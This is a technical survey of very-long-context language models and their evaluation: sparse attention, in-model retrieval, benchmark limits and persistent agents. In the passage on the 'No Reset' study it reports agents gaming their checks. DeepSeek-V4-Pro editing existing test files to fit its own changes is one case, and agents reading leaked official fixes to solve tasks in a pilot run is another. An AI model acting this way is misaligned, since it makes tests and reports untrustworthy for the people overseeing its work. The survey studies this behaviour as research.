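Three groups have reported systems that take in 100 million tokens or more. Their results are all narrower than a reader would expect from the token counts, and none of their tests comes close to the demonstration described above. Microsoft researchers timed LongNet on a billion tokens in 2023. The startup Magic announced a model with a 100-million-token window in 2024. In March 2026, researchers at Shanda Group and Peking University tested question answering over 100 million tokens.

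### LongNet and its billion-token timing

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *LONGNET*, introduced a form of sparse attention that chooses tokens purely by position, which they call dilated attention. A layer cuts the text into segments and compares tokens only with others in the same segment. It does this several times with longer and longer segments, and the longer the segment, the more tokens it skips. These are the patterns in the version they trained on computer code:

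| Segment length | Gap between tokens kept | Tokens kept per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 (every token) | 2,048 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 2,048 |
| 16,384 | 6 | about 2,730 |
| 32,768 | 12 | about 2,730 |

The model attends to all nearby tokens but only to a sparse sample of distant ones. Each attention head starts sampling at a different token, so together the heads cover more positions than one head would.

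The cost is easy to derive. A segment of w tokens with a gap of r keeps w/r tokens, and comparing these with each other takes 2d(w/r)² operations, where d is the width of the layer. The text has N/w segments, so one pattern takes

$$\frac{N}{w} \cdot 2d\left(\frac{w}{r}\right)^2 = 2dN \cdot \frac{w}{r^2}$$

Suppose that w starts at w₀ and r at 1, and that both grow by the same factor α from one pattern to the next. Then w/r² shrinks by α each time, and the total for all patterns is at most

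$$2dN\,w_0\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\alpha^2} + \dots\right) = 2dN\,w_0 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}$$

N now appears only once, so the cost grows in proportion to the length. With w₀ = 2,048 and α = 2, a billion tokens would take about 244,000 times fewer operations than dense attention.

The drawback is that two distant tokens seldom end up in the same sample. If a pattern spanning a billion tokens kept 2,048 of them, it would keep one token in 488,000 and almost certainly skip a 20-token remark. The remark could still influence later text indirectly, through tokens in between, at one step per layer. Ding and colleagues calculate that the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the length. By their formula, a billion tokens takes about 19 steps if the segments double each time and about 10 if they quadruple, and a large model has enough layers for either. But the model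 would have to carry the remark forward through the tokens in between before anything in the text showed that it mattered.

Ding and colleagues measured how long their system took to process a billion tokens at a time. They split the tokens first into many sequences of about 8,000 tokens and then into fewer, longer ones, spreading the longest over many processors. For each length, they averaged the time of a forward pass (one run through the model, with no learning) over 10 runs. The time stayed nearly constant, as it should if the amount of computation depends only on the total number of tokens. They did not train a model at a billion tokens or check whether one could use that much text.

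"LongNet: Scaling Transformers to 1,000,000,000 Tokens" reports language quality only up to 32,768 tokens. It uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On code files of that length, a 12-layer LongNet scored 3.36 after training on sequences of 8,000 tokens and 3.01 after training on 32,000. An older fixed-pattern design with about the same amount of computation scored 3.64. This is good evidence that dilated attention works at 32,000 tokens, but not that it works at a billion, which is about 30,000 times longer.

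Developers have since moved away from choosing distant tokens by position. Ramirez and colleagues write that fixed patterns "have failed on long-context retrieval benchmarks like RULER". Their company sells a rival method, but DeepSeek and MiniMax also choose distant text by its content. Developers still use fixed patterns mainly for nearby text, as in Gemma 4.

### Memory Sparse Attention

Memory Sparse Attention, the system described in *MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is a modified Qwen3-4B that processes text as a collection of separate documents. No token attends to a token in another document, and positions are numbered from zero in each one. The system then averages the keys and values of every 64 neighboring tokens into one entry and adds a routing key for searching.

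When a question arrives, a router compares it with all the routing keys and gives each document the score of its best-matching chunk. The question then attends to the compressed entries of the 16 highest-scoring documents. This happens only in the upper 18 of the model's 36 layers, because Chen and colleagues found that the lower layers do not represent meaning well enough to choose documents. In the lower layers, the question attends only to itself and the answer so far.

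Before answering, the model writes the ID numbers of the documents it considers relevant, and the system adds their original text to the question, so the model doesn't rely on the compressed entries alone. The model can then search again with the longer question, as often as it needs to. For example, to find out where a film's director was born, it might find the article on the film in the first round and use the director's name to find a biography in the second. Chen and colleagues call this process Memory Interleave.

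Both steps raised scores substantially in tests of an earlier version, in which another language model graded answers to four sets of questions from 0 to 5. Removing the original text lowered the average from 3.69 to 2.33, so the compressed entries are evidently much better for finding a document than for answering from it. Removing the repeated searches lowered the score on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, from 4.02 to 3.25.

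Chen and colleagues first trained the model on 159 billion tokens to retrieve documents, then fine-tuned it on question answering with up to 64,000 tokens of documents. They tested it on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, while increasing the documents from 16,000 tokens to 100 million. At 100 million tokens, about 1,500 times the longest training length, the score had fallen 8.8%, from 4.02 to 3.67. A score of 4 means that an answer has all the core information and some harmless extra, and 3 means that it is slightly incomplete. Position numbering restarts at zero in each document, so a larger collection doesn't introduce distances between tokens that are unfamiliar to the model.

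Chen and colleagues used modest hardware, two Nvidia A800 processors with 160 gigabytes of memory in total. They estimate that the compressed cache for 100 million tokens takes 169 gigabytes, so they kept only the routing keys, about 56 gigabytes, on the processors and the rest in ordinary memory. At the same rate, the cache for a billion tokens would take 1.7 terabytes, and its 560 gigabytes of routing keys would fit on three Rubin GPUs. The hardware for a billion tokens therefore already exists, and the harder problem is whether the router would still find the right documents.

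### Comparisons with ordinary retrieval

Memory Sparse Attention averaged 3.76 on nine sets of questions, each with between 277,000 and 10 million tokens of documents. Conventional retrieval systems that used the same small model to write answers averaged at most 3.37 and beat it only on NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts.

Chen and colleagues also compared Memory Sparse Attention with retrieval systems that used much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, and its lead was smaller. The best of these systems averaged 3.58, and Memory Sparse Attention lost to at least one of them on five of the nine sets. It lost by the most on MuSiQue, whose questions need several linked facts, scoring 2.21 against 2.65. Most of its average lead came from MS MARCO and 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the other seven sets, it averaged 3.63 and the best large system averaged 3.66. These results are impressive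 for a model with a sixtieth as many weights, but they don't show that searching inside the model is generally better than searching outside it.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got less favorable results in an independent test, reported in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They asked the released model to name the one document that best answered a question, from collections of up to about a million tokens. To make this harder, they added up to 24 documents per question that resembled the right one. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's first choice was correct.

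| Questions | Documents | Memory Sparse Attention | Ordinary vector search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 500 → 10,000 | 93.8 → 16.0 | 95.5 → 20.2 |
| HotpotQA | 500 → 10,000 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 99.0 → 79.5 |
| Natural Questions | 500 → 8,607 | 59.7 → 18.6 | 95.5 → 39.6 |

The vector search performed better at every size tested. Its model had only 0.6 billion weights, but it had the advantage of training data from the same family of benchmarks.

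A drop to 16% at a million tokens is hard to reconcile with a loss of 8.8% at 100 million. The tasks differ, since Chen and colleagues scored the final answer and let the model consult several documents, but near-misses, meaning text that closely resembles the right document, probably matter more. If most of the text added to reach 100 million tokens was easy to tell apart from the right document, routing was easy. An agent's log would be closer to the million-token test, because the agent does similar work every day.

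Gollapudi and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in a smaller model of their own, whose accuracy on MS MARCO fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. In one late layer, the right document contributed 91% of the attention output when there were 500 documents and 1% when there were 10,000. This is the softmax effect described in the first section. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size raised accuracy to 16.5%. Letting only the best 256 documents into the upper layers raised it to 18.8%, close to the accuracy of vector search.

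Searching inside the model had one clear advantage over vector search, on a test called LIMIT. In LIMIT, the question shares particular words with the right biography, and general similarity of meaning is little help. At about 1.7 million tokens, the small model with both changes was right 13.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for vector search. Both figures are low, but the gap suggests that attention can find matches that a single vector per document misses.

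### Magic's 100-million-token model

Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) announced LTM-2-mini, a model whose context can hold about 10 million lines of code. The company said that storing an ordinary cache of 100 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, then a leading open model, would take 638 H100 processors per user, while LTM-2-mini needed a small fraction of one. That implies LTM-2-mini uses well under 800 bytes per token, less than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs in late 2026. Magic didn't disclose how the model works.

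Its evidence came from a test called HashHop. The prompt is a shuffled list of pairs of random strings, such as "YOJVrdjK → WKPUyWON", and the model must follow the chain from pair to pair, beginning with one string. A model trained on such strings made no errors up to 32 million tokens. At 100 million, it was right 85% to 95% of the time, depending on the number of steps. When it had to jump two steps without writing down the string in between, it was right 80% of the time, and less often on longer jumps.

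Random strings are a demanding test of storage, because a model can't compress them or guess which will matter. But they make selection easy, because the model never has to choose between similar passages. The test also doesn't measure how well a model tracks order, because Magic shuffled the pairs. Magic's other evidence was a small prototype that wrote a calculator with an unfamiliar programming framework and added a password-strength meter to an existing program. The company conceded that the prototype's coding ability was not yet good enough.

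Magic had raised $515 million by then and said it was training a larger version. It released little publicly after that, and *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026), an outsider's attempt to learn from HashHop, described the company in January 2026 as having gone silent. In September, Magic explained in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had trained a small long-context model in late 2024, but its first attempts at larger ones "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". It then spent much of its effort on making ordinary training stable and efficient.

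Magic now calls its long-context work "quite mature" and plans to train agents that keep learning after release through their context, which is close to the use Epoch AI has in mind. But the September update gives no context length or long-context test, and Magic had not yet released the model. The evidence for the 100-million-token claim therefore still comes from 2024 tests on random strings.

### Newer runs above 10 million tokens

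The other published runs above 10 million tokens are shorter. The hierarchical sparse models described in the previous section reached 16 and 32 million tokens on synthetic tasks, and SubQ 1.1 Small reached 12 million. Ramirez and colleagues built SubQ 1.1 Small from an open model with a 262,000-token window. They extended the window in stages to two million tokens and did most of the long training at one million, so the 12-million-token test was six times as long as the longest sequence in that training. They say they have also used the method to train on 12-million-token sequences, but they don't describe the resulting model.

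Research models have been ahead of products. The 12 million tokens in Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ* were for a research model, while the product preview had a one-million-token window. On MRCR v2, which requires finding several pieces of information in a long text, the company reported a score of 83 for the research model and 65.9 for the product. A third party verified only the product's score.

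### Three questions about a context window

In an ordinary context window, any token can influence any later one, the model can tell what order the tokens came in, and an answer can draw on every part of the text. A system that lacks one of these properties may still be useful, but its token count isn't comparable to that of GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4.

| System | Can any token influence any later one? | Is order kept? | Can an answer draw on every part? |
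|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | Yes | Yes | Yes, though often with tiny weights |
| LongNet | Yes, but mostly through other tokens | Yes | Only indirectly, for most distant text |
| Memory Sparse Attention | Only within a document, or if the router chooses the document | Only within a document | No, only on the chosen documents |
| LTM-2-mini | Undisclosed | Untested | Untested |
| SubQ 1.1 Small | Yes, if the layer selects it | Yes | Untested at 12 million tokens |

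SubQ 1.1 Small comes closest to an ordinary context window because each token can select any earlier token and positions run continuously through the text. It is doubtful whether the model can combine information from the whole text, since each token reads only about 16,000 others and the test at 12 million tokens required finding only a single code. At 128,000 tokens, its few errors on RULER were mostly in counting words across the whole text. One way to reduce this weakness is to give the model summaries of the parts it doesn't open, as in the tree method of Wang and colleagues.

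Memory Sparse Attention fails all three tests for text that spans documents. It is better described as a search engine built into a language model, with an index of 100 million tokens. Chen and colleagues say that it struggles when evidence is spread over several documents that depend closely on each other.

### An agent's log is not a set of documents

These limits may not matter much for a library, because one encyclopedia article seldom depends on another and the model can read them in any order. But the payments agent's history is a single sequence in which nearly every entry depends on earlier ones. To use Memory Sparse Attention, the company would have to split this log into documents, perhaps one for each code change.

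Suppose an entry from the third month reads "Made the same fix for the other bank." In an ordinary window, the tokens of "the other bank" can attend to the earlier entry that names it, so their keys can carry information about that bank. If the model encodes the entry separately, the keys lack that information, and a later search for that bank may miss the entry. The agent also loses the advantage, described earlier, that a copy reading the complete log ends up in the same state as the original agent. The agent could avoid some of these problems by writing every entry so that it makes sense alone, but the commands and test results in the log would still lack their context.

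Dates in the entries would restore much of their order. If the refund limit changed three times, the router would probably find all three entries, and the model could see which was the latest. But dates don't help if the router misses an entry. Working out what a file contained after 60 edits requires every edit in sequence, and the router chooses 16 documents at a time by how well they match the question. Repeated searches could find more of the edits, but the model would have to notice that some were missing.

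Questions about the whole record are harder still. No set of 16 documents is enough to count the changes that reviewers rejected for style. The recursive language model described earlier suits this task.

LongNet would keep the log in order, but the agent could read the reviewer's remark directly only if it happened to fall at a sampled position. SubQ's method would also keep the order, and the agent could read the remark wherever it fell, as long as the method's selection found it among all the similar ones.

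Separate documents have practical advantages for an agent. Deleting a wrong record doesn't require the model to reprocess everything after it. The company could also encode new records in parallel and share them among many agents. A sensible design might keep the latest million tokens in an ordinary window, where each entry can refer to earlier ones, and use a router for older months. Chen and colleagues' model already has the structure for this, since the question and answer follow the chosen documents as an ordinary sequence. They mention long agent histories as a possible use, but their experiments cover only question answering and needle tests. The file-editing questions in *TrajLong* would be a good first test on a real log.

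## Whether models make good use of very long inputs

By late 2026 the best models could find and copy passages in a million-token input almost without error. They do worse when an answer depends on many parts of the text, and the difference grows as the input gets longer.

### Context rot and what has improved

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. Two years later, researchers at the database company Chroma tested 18 models and found that accuracy fell as the input grew, long before the window was full, an effect they called context rot. Accuracy fell sooner when the question and the answer used different words, or when the text contained sentences that resembled the answer.

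The clearest sign of progress is a test called MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). The model reads a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. Some requests are identical, for example eight requests for a poem about tapirs, and the model has to reproduce one particular poem, say the third. The score measures how closely its reply matches the original. OpenAI gives these scores for the second version of the test, with eight identical requests:

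| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512,000 to a million tokens | 73.8 | 96.3 |

In 2025 Epoch AI found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 80% on a test of this kind only up to 8,000 tokens, so the usable length has grown at least 64-fold in little more than a year. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges", which seems right for copying at up to a million tokens. But even Astra lost a few points when the length roughly doubled, and reaching a billion tokens would take another ten doublings.

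### What the main tests measure

| Test | Task | Why a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Single needle | Find one planted sentence | The sentence stands out, and the question describes it |
| RULER | 13 synthetic tasks: eight kinds of needle, a chain of variables, two word counts and two sets of questions | An average can hide a failure on one task |
| MRCR | Reproduce one of several similar passages | The model only has to copy |
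| LongBench v2 | 503 multiple-choice questions on real documents, from 8,000 to 2 million words | Many answers depend on a small part of the text |
| AA-LCR | 100 questions across sets of real documents, about 100,000 tokens each | It says little about longer inputs |
| OOLONG | Classify nearly every line, then count or compare | A program can split the text and add up the results |

SubQ Savant's 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens is the best published result for a commercial model beyond a million. But it is an average over 13 tasks, and perfect scores on 12 of them with about 4% on the last would give the same figure. Its scores may be uneven, as the tree method's were at a million tokens, where some tasks scored 100 and others below 30, as described earlier.

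At around 100,000 tokens, the leading small models score similarly. On AA-LCR, Subquadratic reports 81.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5, just behind the three models compared earlier (Savant, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5), but 72.3% for Gemini Hydrogen. Savant also scored 68% on LongBench v2. The benchmark's developers report that human experts with 15 minutes for each question scored 54%.

These are good scores on hard questions, but they are weak evidence that models use long windows well. When Belcak and colleagues limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a 16,000-token window and let it search the documents, it scored slightly higher on both tests than it did with the full text. Because a model can do well on these tests while reading only a small part of the input, a good score doesn't show that it can use all of it.

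Handling long inputs also takes several distinct abilities. Peng and colleagues ran two older models on several tests. On MRCR, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B only 16.7, but they scored 25.0 and 24.0 on GSM-Infinite, where the model solves arithmetic problems whose steps are scattered through a long text. In training, Qwen3-14B gained most on MRCR from practice at retrieving passages, and most on GSM-Infinite from practice at tracking changes to files.

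### Following links across a million tokens

GraphWalks, which requires more than copying, gives the model a long list of links between points with random names, such as "a3f9 → 07bc". In one version, the model has to name every point that links directly to a given point (its parents). In the other, it starts at one point, follows the links for a set number of steps and lists the points it reaches. The scores below, which Anthropic published in June 2026, combine the share of the right points that a model listed with the share of its listed points that were right.

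| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, a million | Following links, 256,000 | Following links, a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 74.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

When the input grew to a million tokens, Mythos 5's score fell by only 2.5 points on finding parents but by nearly 12 on following links. It also improved on Opus 4.8 much more at finding parents than at following links.

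The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a little unfair. Anthropic took that model's scores from OpenAI's announcement, but scored its own models after correcting a rule that gave no credit for rightly answering "none". The correction probably accounts for only a small part of the gap of more than 30 points. The longest problems exceed the million-token limit of Anthropic's public service, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the test. Anthropic must have run its models with a somewhat larger window.

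In the newer system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses a different kind of long-context test, ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, and Anthropic scored the 166 on which the original program reliably passed its own tests. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, Fable 5 86.3% and Claude Opus 5 85.4%. Some of Fable 5.1's attempts filled the million-token window.

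ProgramBench is much closer to real work than a list of random links. But an agent can reopen its source files whenever it needs them, and a model that programs better will score higher with the same memory, so the result doesn't isolate how well the model used its window. Neither company's announcement includes a score on OOLONG. GPT-5's 44% at 131,000 tokens is from 2025, and current models are probably much better, but it is unclear by how much.

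### The dilution calculation

One cause of errors in long texts follows directly from the softmax formula. Suppose one token is relevant and its score is Δ higher than the scores of N other tokens, which are all equal. Its share of the attention is

$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N}$$

The share is one half when e^Δ = N, which means

$$\Delta = \ln N$$

This gives the leads mentioned in the first section, 13.8 for a million tokens and 20.7 for a billion. A 90% share requires a lead larger by ln 9, or 2.2, at any length.

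A model could overcome much of this obstacle by increasing its attention scores. The logarithm of a billion is 1.5 times the logarithm of a million, so a head that gives the right token half its attention at a million tokens could do the same at a billion if all its scores were 1.5 times as large. A model can learn to do this by producing longer query vectors. Irrelevant text has almost no effect on heads that select this sharply. A model trained on short texts did not need such large score gaps between relevant and irrelevant tokens, which may explain some context rot.

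Sparse attention avoids the problem in a different way. If a layer selects 4,096 tokens and applies softmax only to those, the right token competes with 4,095 others instead of a billion, and a lead of ln 4,096, or about 8.3, is enough. This works only if the selection includes the right token.

### Distractors

Real text contains passages that resemble the answer, and their scores are much closer to the right one. Let M be the number of these near-matches and δ the lead of the right token over them. The share becomes

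$$w = \frac{1}{1 + M e^{-\delta} + N e^{-\Delta}}$$

Suppose the right token's attention score, before softmax, is 25 higher than that of ordinary text and 2 higher than that of near-matches. A billion tokens of ordinary text have almost no effect, since their combined weight relative to the right token is N·e^(−Δ), or about 0.014, where N is the number of tokens and Δ is the score difference. Ten near-matches still reduce the right token's share of attention to 42%, and 10,000 reduce it to 0.07%. To keep half the attention against 10,000 near-matches, the right token's score would have to be 9.2 higher than theirs.

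When an agent does similar work every day, the number of near-matches in its log grows roughly in proportion to the log's length. If the payments agent's log contains ten remarks about exchange rates in the first million tokens, it may contain 10,000 in a billion. The number of near-matches is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the length of the text. This would explain why Memory Sparse Attention did worse at a million tokens with near-matches added than at 100 million.

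Sharper selection helps only partly. Multiplying all scores by 1.5 increases the right token's lead from 2 to 3, which raises its share against 10,000 near-matches from 0.07% to 0.2%. If a near-match scores higher than the right token, sharpening makes the error worse. Sparse layers have a similar problem because their selection keeps near-matches. If a layer keeps 2,048 tokens and its scorer can't distinguish the right token from 10,000 near-matches, the right token has about a 20% chance of being kept.

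A model can do better only if its queries and keys contain the detail that distinguishes the right passage, such as the name of the bank or the month of the remark. MRCR tests one such detail, the order of identical requests. Astra's results show that models can learn to use this order at a million tokens, though the test included only eight identical requests.

### Combining many items

Some answers require a chain of lookups. In GraphWalks, a model can't look for the second link until it has found the first, because the first supplies the name to search for. If the model doesn't write down intermediate results, each step therefore needs at least one more layer, and models have only dozens of layers, most of which are used for other computation.

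Errors also build up along the chain. Suppose each point links to three others and the model has to follow links for three steps. It must look up 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 points to find the 27 at the end. If each lookup succeeds 97.5% of the time, all 13 succeed only 72% of the time. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on single lookups at a million tokens and 79.4 on following links. This is roughly the expected drop, although the scoring gives partial credit and the actual graphs may have a different shape.

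Counting is difficult for another reason. Attention produces a weighted average, so a head that spreads its weight evenly over a million lines can output the proportion that have some property. But near one half, a 16-bit number can represent that proportion only in steps of about one part in 2,000, or about 500 lines in a million. A model could store a more exact count across several numbers, but it would have to learn how. The head also has to spread its attention over every relevant line, whereas finding a needle requires concentrating it on one.

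Sparse attention makes tasks that depend on many parts of the input harder. If 50,000 lines matter and a layer reads 2,048 tokens per query, it needs at least 25 queries to read even one token from each line. Some designs add averages of the unselected text, which give the model a rough impression of that text but not an exact count.

### Ten years of records

Suppose a company has ten years of contracts, minutes and reports, totalling a billion tokens in a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, and asks a model to list every contradiction in them. A perfect score on a needle-in-a-haystack test at a billion tokens would be little evidence that the model could do this.

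In a needle test, the question describes what to look for. Here the model has to come up with its own question for each document, such as whether any other document gives a different delivery date for the same order, so it has to do a million lookups instead of one. A model that answered all thousand questions on a needle test correctly would probably have a failure rate below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 3,000 misses in a million lookups.

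False alarms are a bigger problem. A million documents form 5×10¹¹ pairs, so a model that wrongly saw a contradiction in one pair out of a million would report 500,000 that don't exist. A real model's rate should be much lower, because most pairs are unrelated and easy to dismiss. But even if only one pair in a thousand were close enough to confuse it, the same error rate on those pairs would produce 500 false reports. Needle tests don't measure this, because the text always contains exactly one right answer and the model never has to decide whether there is none.

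The position of the instruction also matters. If it comes before the records, the model can compare each document with earlier ones for conflicting statements as it reads, and then only has to collect what it found. If it comes after them, the model has to rely on what it stored before it had the instruction. Putting the instruction first is probably more accurate, but the provider could then not reuse its cache of the records, and each new instruction would cost another $100 at Savant's prices.

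### Reasoning and repeated reading

A model that writes down the first link in a chain can use all its layers again to find the second, so reasoning removes the limit on the number of steps. It can also list all eight poems about tapirs in order before choosing the third. OpenAI reports each model's best MRCR score at any level of reasoning effort, so some of Astra's advantage may come from longer or better reasoning.

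Models often fail on a long text and then succeed on a second try. Peng and colleagues gave each model three attempts and reported both the average and the best. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 59.5 on MRCR, but its best attempts scored 73.5. On GSM-Infinite the figures were 25.0 and 42.7. The model evidently could have used the necessary information more often than it did. A user would gain less from repeated attempts, because the researchers knew the right answer and could pick the best attempt, while a user would have to choose by majority vote or have the model check its own work.

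Models can do better when they read a long input in pieces instead of all at once. On a set of multiple-choice questions about code from LongBench v2, Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5's score from 24% to 66% by letting it call models on parts of the input. The inputs ran up to 4.2 million tokens, so some of the gain came from questions whose text didn't fit in GPT-5's window.

Output limits seriously constrain reasoning within one long window when a task depends on every line. A billion-token log with 20 tokens a line contains 50 million lines. Writing a two-token label for each would take 100 million tokens, or more than eleven days at 100 tokens a second. GPT-6 Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens in one answer, enough to label 64,000 lines, or about 1.3 million tokens of log. A model could label lines as it reads without writing the labels out, but the OOLONG results suggest that models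 have done this imperfectly so far.

A harness that divides the log among thousands of parallel calls can write the same labels in minutes. This will probably remain the better method for counting and classifying even if someone builds a good billion-token model. A long window should be more useful for tasks like the refund bug with two causes, where the model can't tell in advance which distant passages belong together.

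### A test of whether the window is used

Such a test could use the continuous record proposed earlier for a demonstration at 100 million tokens, with questions worded differently from the passages that answer them. To check whether distant lines influence a model's answers, researchers could make a second copy of the record and change several hundred separate facts in it, such as an amount, a date or a reviewer's name, along with any later lines that repeat them. Each change would alter the right answer to one question. The model would get credit for a question only if it answered correctly on both copies, so a lucky guess or general knowledge would seldom be enough.

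The questions should form three groups of 400, which is enough to measure each score to within about five points:

| Group | Example from the payments agent's log |
|---|---|
| Lookup among near-matches | Which bank did the reviewer say revises its rates after midnight? |
| Joining passages at least 10 million tokens apart | Which server restart coincided with a rate revision? |
| Whole-record questions | How many changes did reviewers reject only for style? |

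In a separate task, the model would look for every contradiction in the record, including 200 that researchers had planted at varying distances. Researchers would count how many of these the model found and have people check the others it reported, since a real log will contain some contradictions that nobody planted.

The same questions should then be asked at one million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, once with the number of near-matches fixed at ten and once with the number increasing as the text grows. A drop in accuracy in the first version would point to dilution or unfamiliar distances, and any further drop in the second would point to distractors.

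Every score also needs two comparisons. For the lookup and joining questions, the model should answer once with only the relevant passages in its window, which shows how hard the questions are without the long text. If S is the score with the full record, S₀ the score with no record and S₁ the score with only the relevant passages, the share of the available information that the model used is roughly

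$$U = \frac{S - S_0}{S_1 - S_0}$$

If a model scores 70 with the full record, 10 without it and 90 with the relevant passages, U is 0.75. For whole-record questions, where nearly every line is relevant, the program's exact count can serve as the ceiling. The second comparison is with the same model given a 100,000-token window and the record in files, which it can search or pass to other models in pieces.

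At Savant's prices, reading both copies at 100 million tokens would cost $20, and asking 1,200 questions on each copy would cost about $2,400. Output and the shorter runs would cost extra, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training such a model.

A reasonable standard would be a U of at least 0.9 on lookups and joined passages at 100 million tokens, with near-matches growing in proportion to the text, and a clear lead over the short-window agent on joined passages and contradictions. A model that passed only the lookups would be doing what an ordinary search index can do for much less money.

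## Whether agents do better when they keep their whole history

An agent with a giant window would rely mostly on text from its own past work, including old plans, command output and mistakes. If the argument from experience is right, that record should make it better at its next task. Researchers have begun to test this on persistent agents, which keep their conversation, files and notes from one task to the next.

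### Forty tasks in one session

In *No Reset* (2026), Froger, Bettini and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran two existing benchmarks without resetting the agent between tasks. In GAIA2, the agent is a personal assistant on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. The researchers arranged 255 of its tasks into 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks each. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent fixes reported problems in real software. They arranged 420 of these problems in historical order, with up to 40 from the same project in a row. Before each problem, the harness set the code to its state when work on that problem began, but the agent kept its conversation and home directory. The context window held 200,000 tokens, and the harness summarized older history when it filled up.

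The researchers kept the tasks and grading the same, so they could compare each result with that of an agent that started fresh. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points.

| Model | GAIA2, finding information | GAIA2, taking actions | SWE-Bench Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 | −2.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.3 | −6.3 | −6.1 | −5.9 |

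None of the three models did better on average in a running session, and two did only slightly worse, but all three became less consistent. GPT-5.4 solved 44.5% of the SWE-Bench Pro problems on all three attempts when it started fresh, but only 36.9% in a running session. Its average hardly changed.

### Less work per task, and inherited mistakes

Even when their scores did not drop, the agents that kept their history wrote 20% to 60% less per task than agents that started fresh. On GAIA2 this began with the second task, long before the window was full. On SWE-Bench Pro they also looked at 24% to 32% fewer files. Opus 4.6 wrote about 7,900 tokens per problem instead of 14,600 and scored nearly the same, presumably because its window already held information about the code. This is good evidence that keeping earlier work in the window is useful, although every call costs more because the model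 has to read a longer history.

On GAIA2, the agents often wrote small programs to process the phone's data and saved them for later tasks. One program fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so any later task that reused it would miss any contacts beyond that. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with programs that had a fixed stopping point, and 86.7% with programs that checked whether they had fetched everything. Harder tasks may explain part of this difference. A longer window wouldn't necessarily prevent such errors, because an agent that assumes its old program works has no reason to reread it.

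DeepSeek-V4-Pro took more damaging shortcuts. It committed early to broad code changes and then edited existing test files to fit them, 542 times in running sessions compared with 56 times when it started fresh.

The clearest case of learning across tasks happened by accident, when an error in the setup of a pilot run left the projects' later history readable. The agents discovered during the first tasks that they could look up the official fixes, and they solved every task from the third on. Agents that started fresh each time never discovered this.

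### A million tokens of raw history

Froger and colleagues then reran SWE-Bench Pro with a million-token window, which let the agent keep nearly all of its history, up to about 900,000 tokens, instead of summarizing it repeatedly. The table again shows the change from a fresh start.

| Model | 200,000-token window with summaries | Million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.8 | −7.1 |
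| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −6.1 | −15.1 |

This is the most direct evidence so far on how a giant window would affect agents, and it is unfavorable. Poor retrieval probably isn't the whole explanation. Opus 4.6 scores 92.9 at a million tokens on MRCR, a test of copying the right passage from several similar ones, yet it still lost seven points in this study. The agents also wrote less and less as each session went on, compared with a fresh start. Froger and colleagues did not separate the possible causes, which include stale beliefs, reduced effort and difficulty with long inputs.

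The result may not carry over to current models, since GPT-6 Astra performs much better with a million tokens than its predecessors. A full history was also unlikely to help much on these tasks, because each problem came with its own description and an agent with no history could solve it from the code alone. With the payments agent's refund bug, however, part of the explanation exists only in an old remark.

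With a very short window of 32,000 tokens on GAIA2, the harness had to summarize often, which lowered scores by 2 to 12 points even when the agent started each task fresh. In running sessions, two of the three models then wrote more than they did from a fresh start, because they had to work out again what the summaries had left out. In the 200,000-token window, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's output per problem rose from 29% of its fresh-start amount just before a summary to 46% just after, but it didn't solve noticeably more.

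### Training without resets

Developers usually train agents on single tasks that start with an empty window. Froger and colleagues suspected that this leaves agents unprepared for long sessions, and tested this on Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights. It solved 45.8% of SWE-Bench Pro problems when it started with an empty window, but only 25.6% in sessions already under way.

Their training method, Seq-RL, starts by letting the untrained model work through a series of smartphone tasks until its history exceeds about 100,000 tokens. The researchers freeze that state. Only about a quarter of the tasks in it succeeded, so the history contains plenty of mistakes. From the frozen state, the model makes eight separate attempts at the next six tasks, with no reset between tasks. The reward for task i combines its own result r with the average result of the later tasks in the same attempt:

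$$R_i = 0.85\, r_i + 0.15 \cdot \text{average}(r_{i+1}, \dots, r_6)$$

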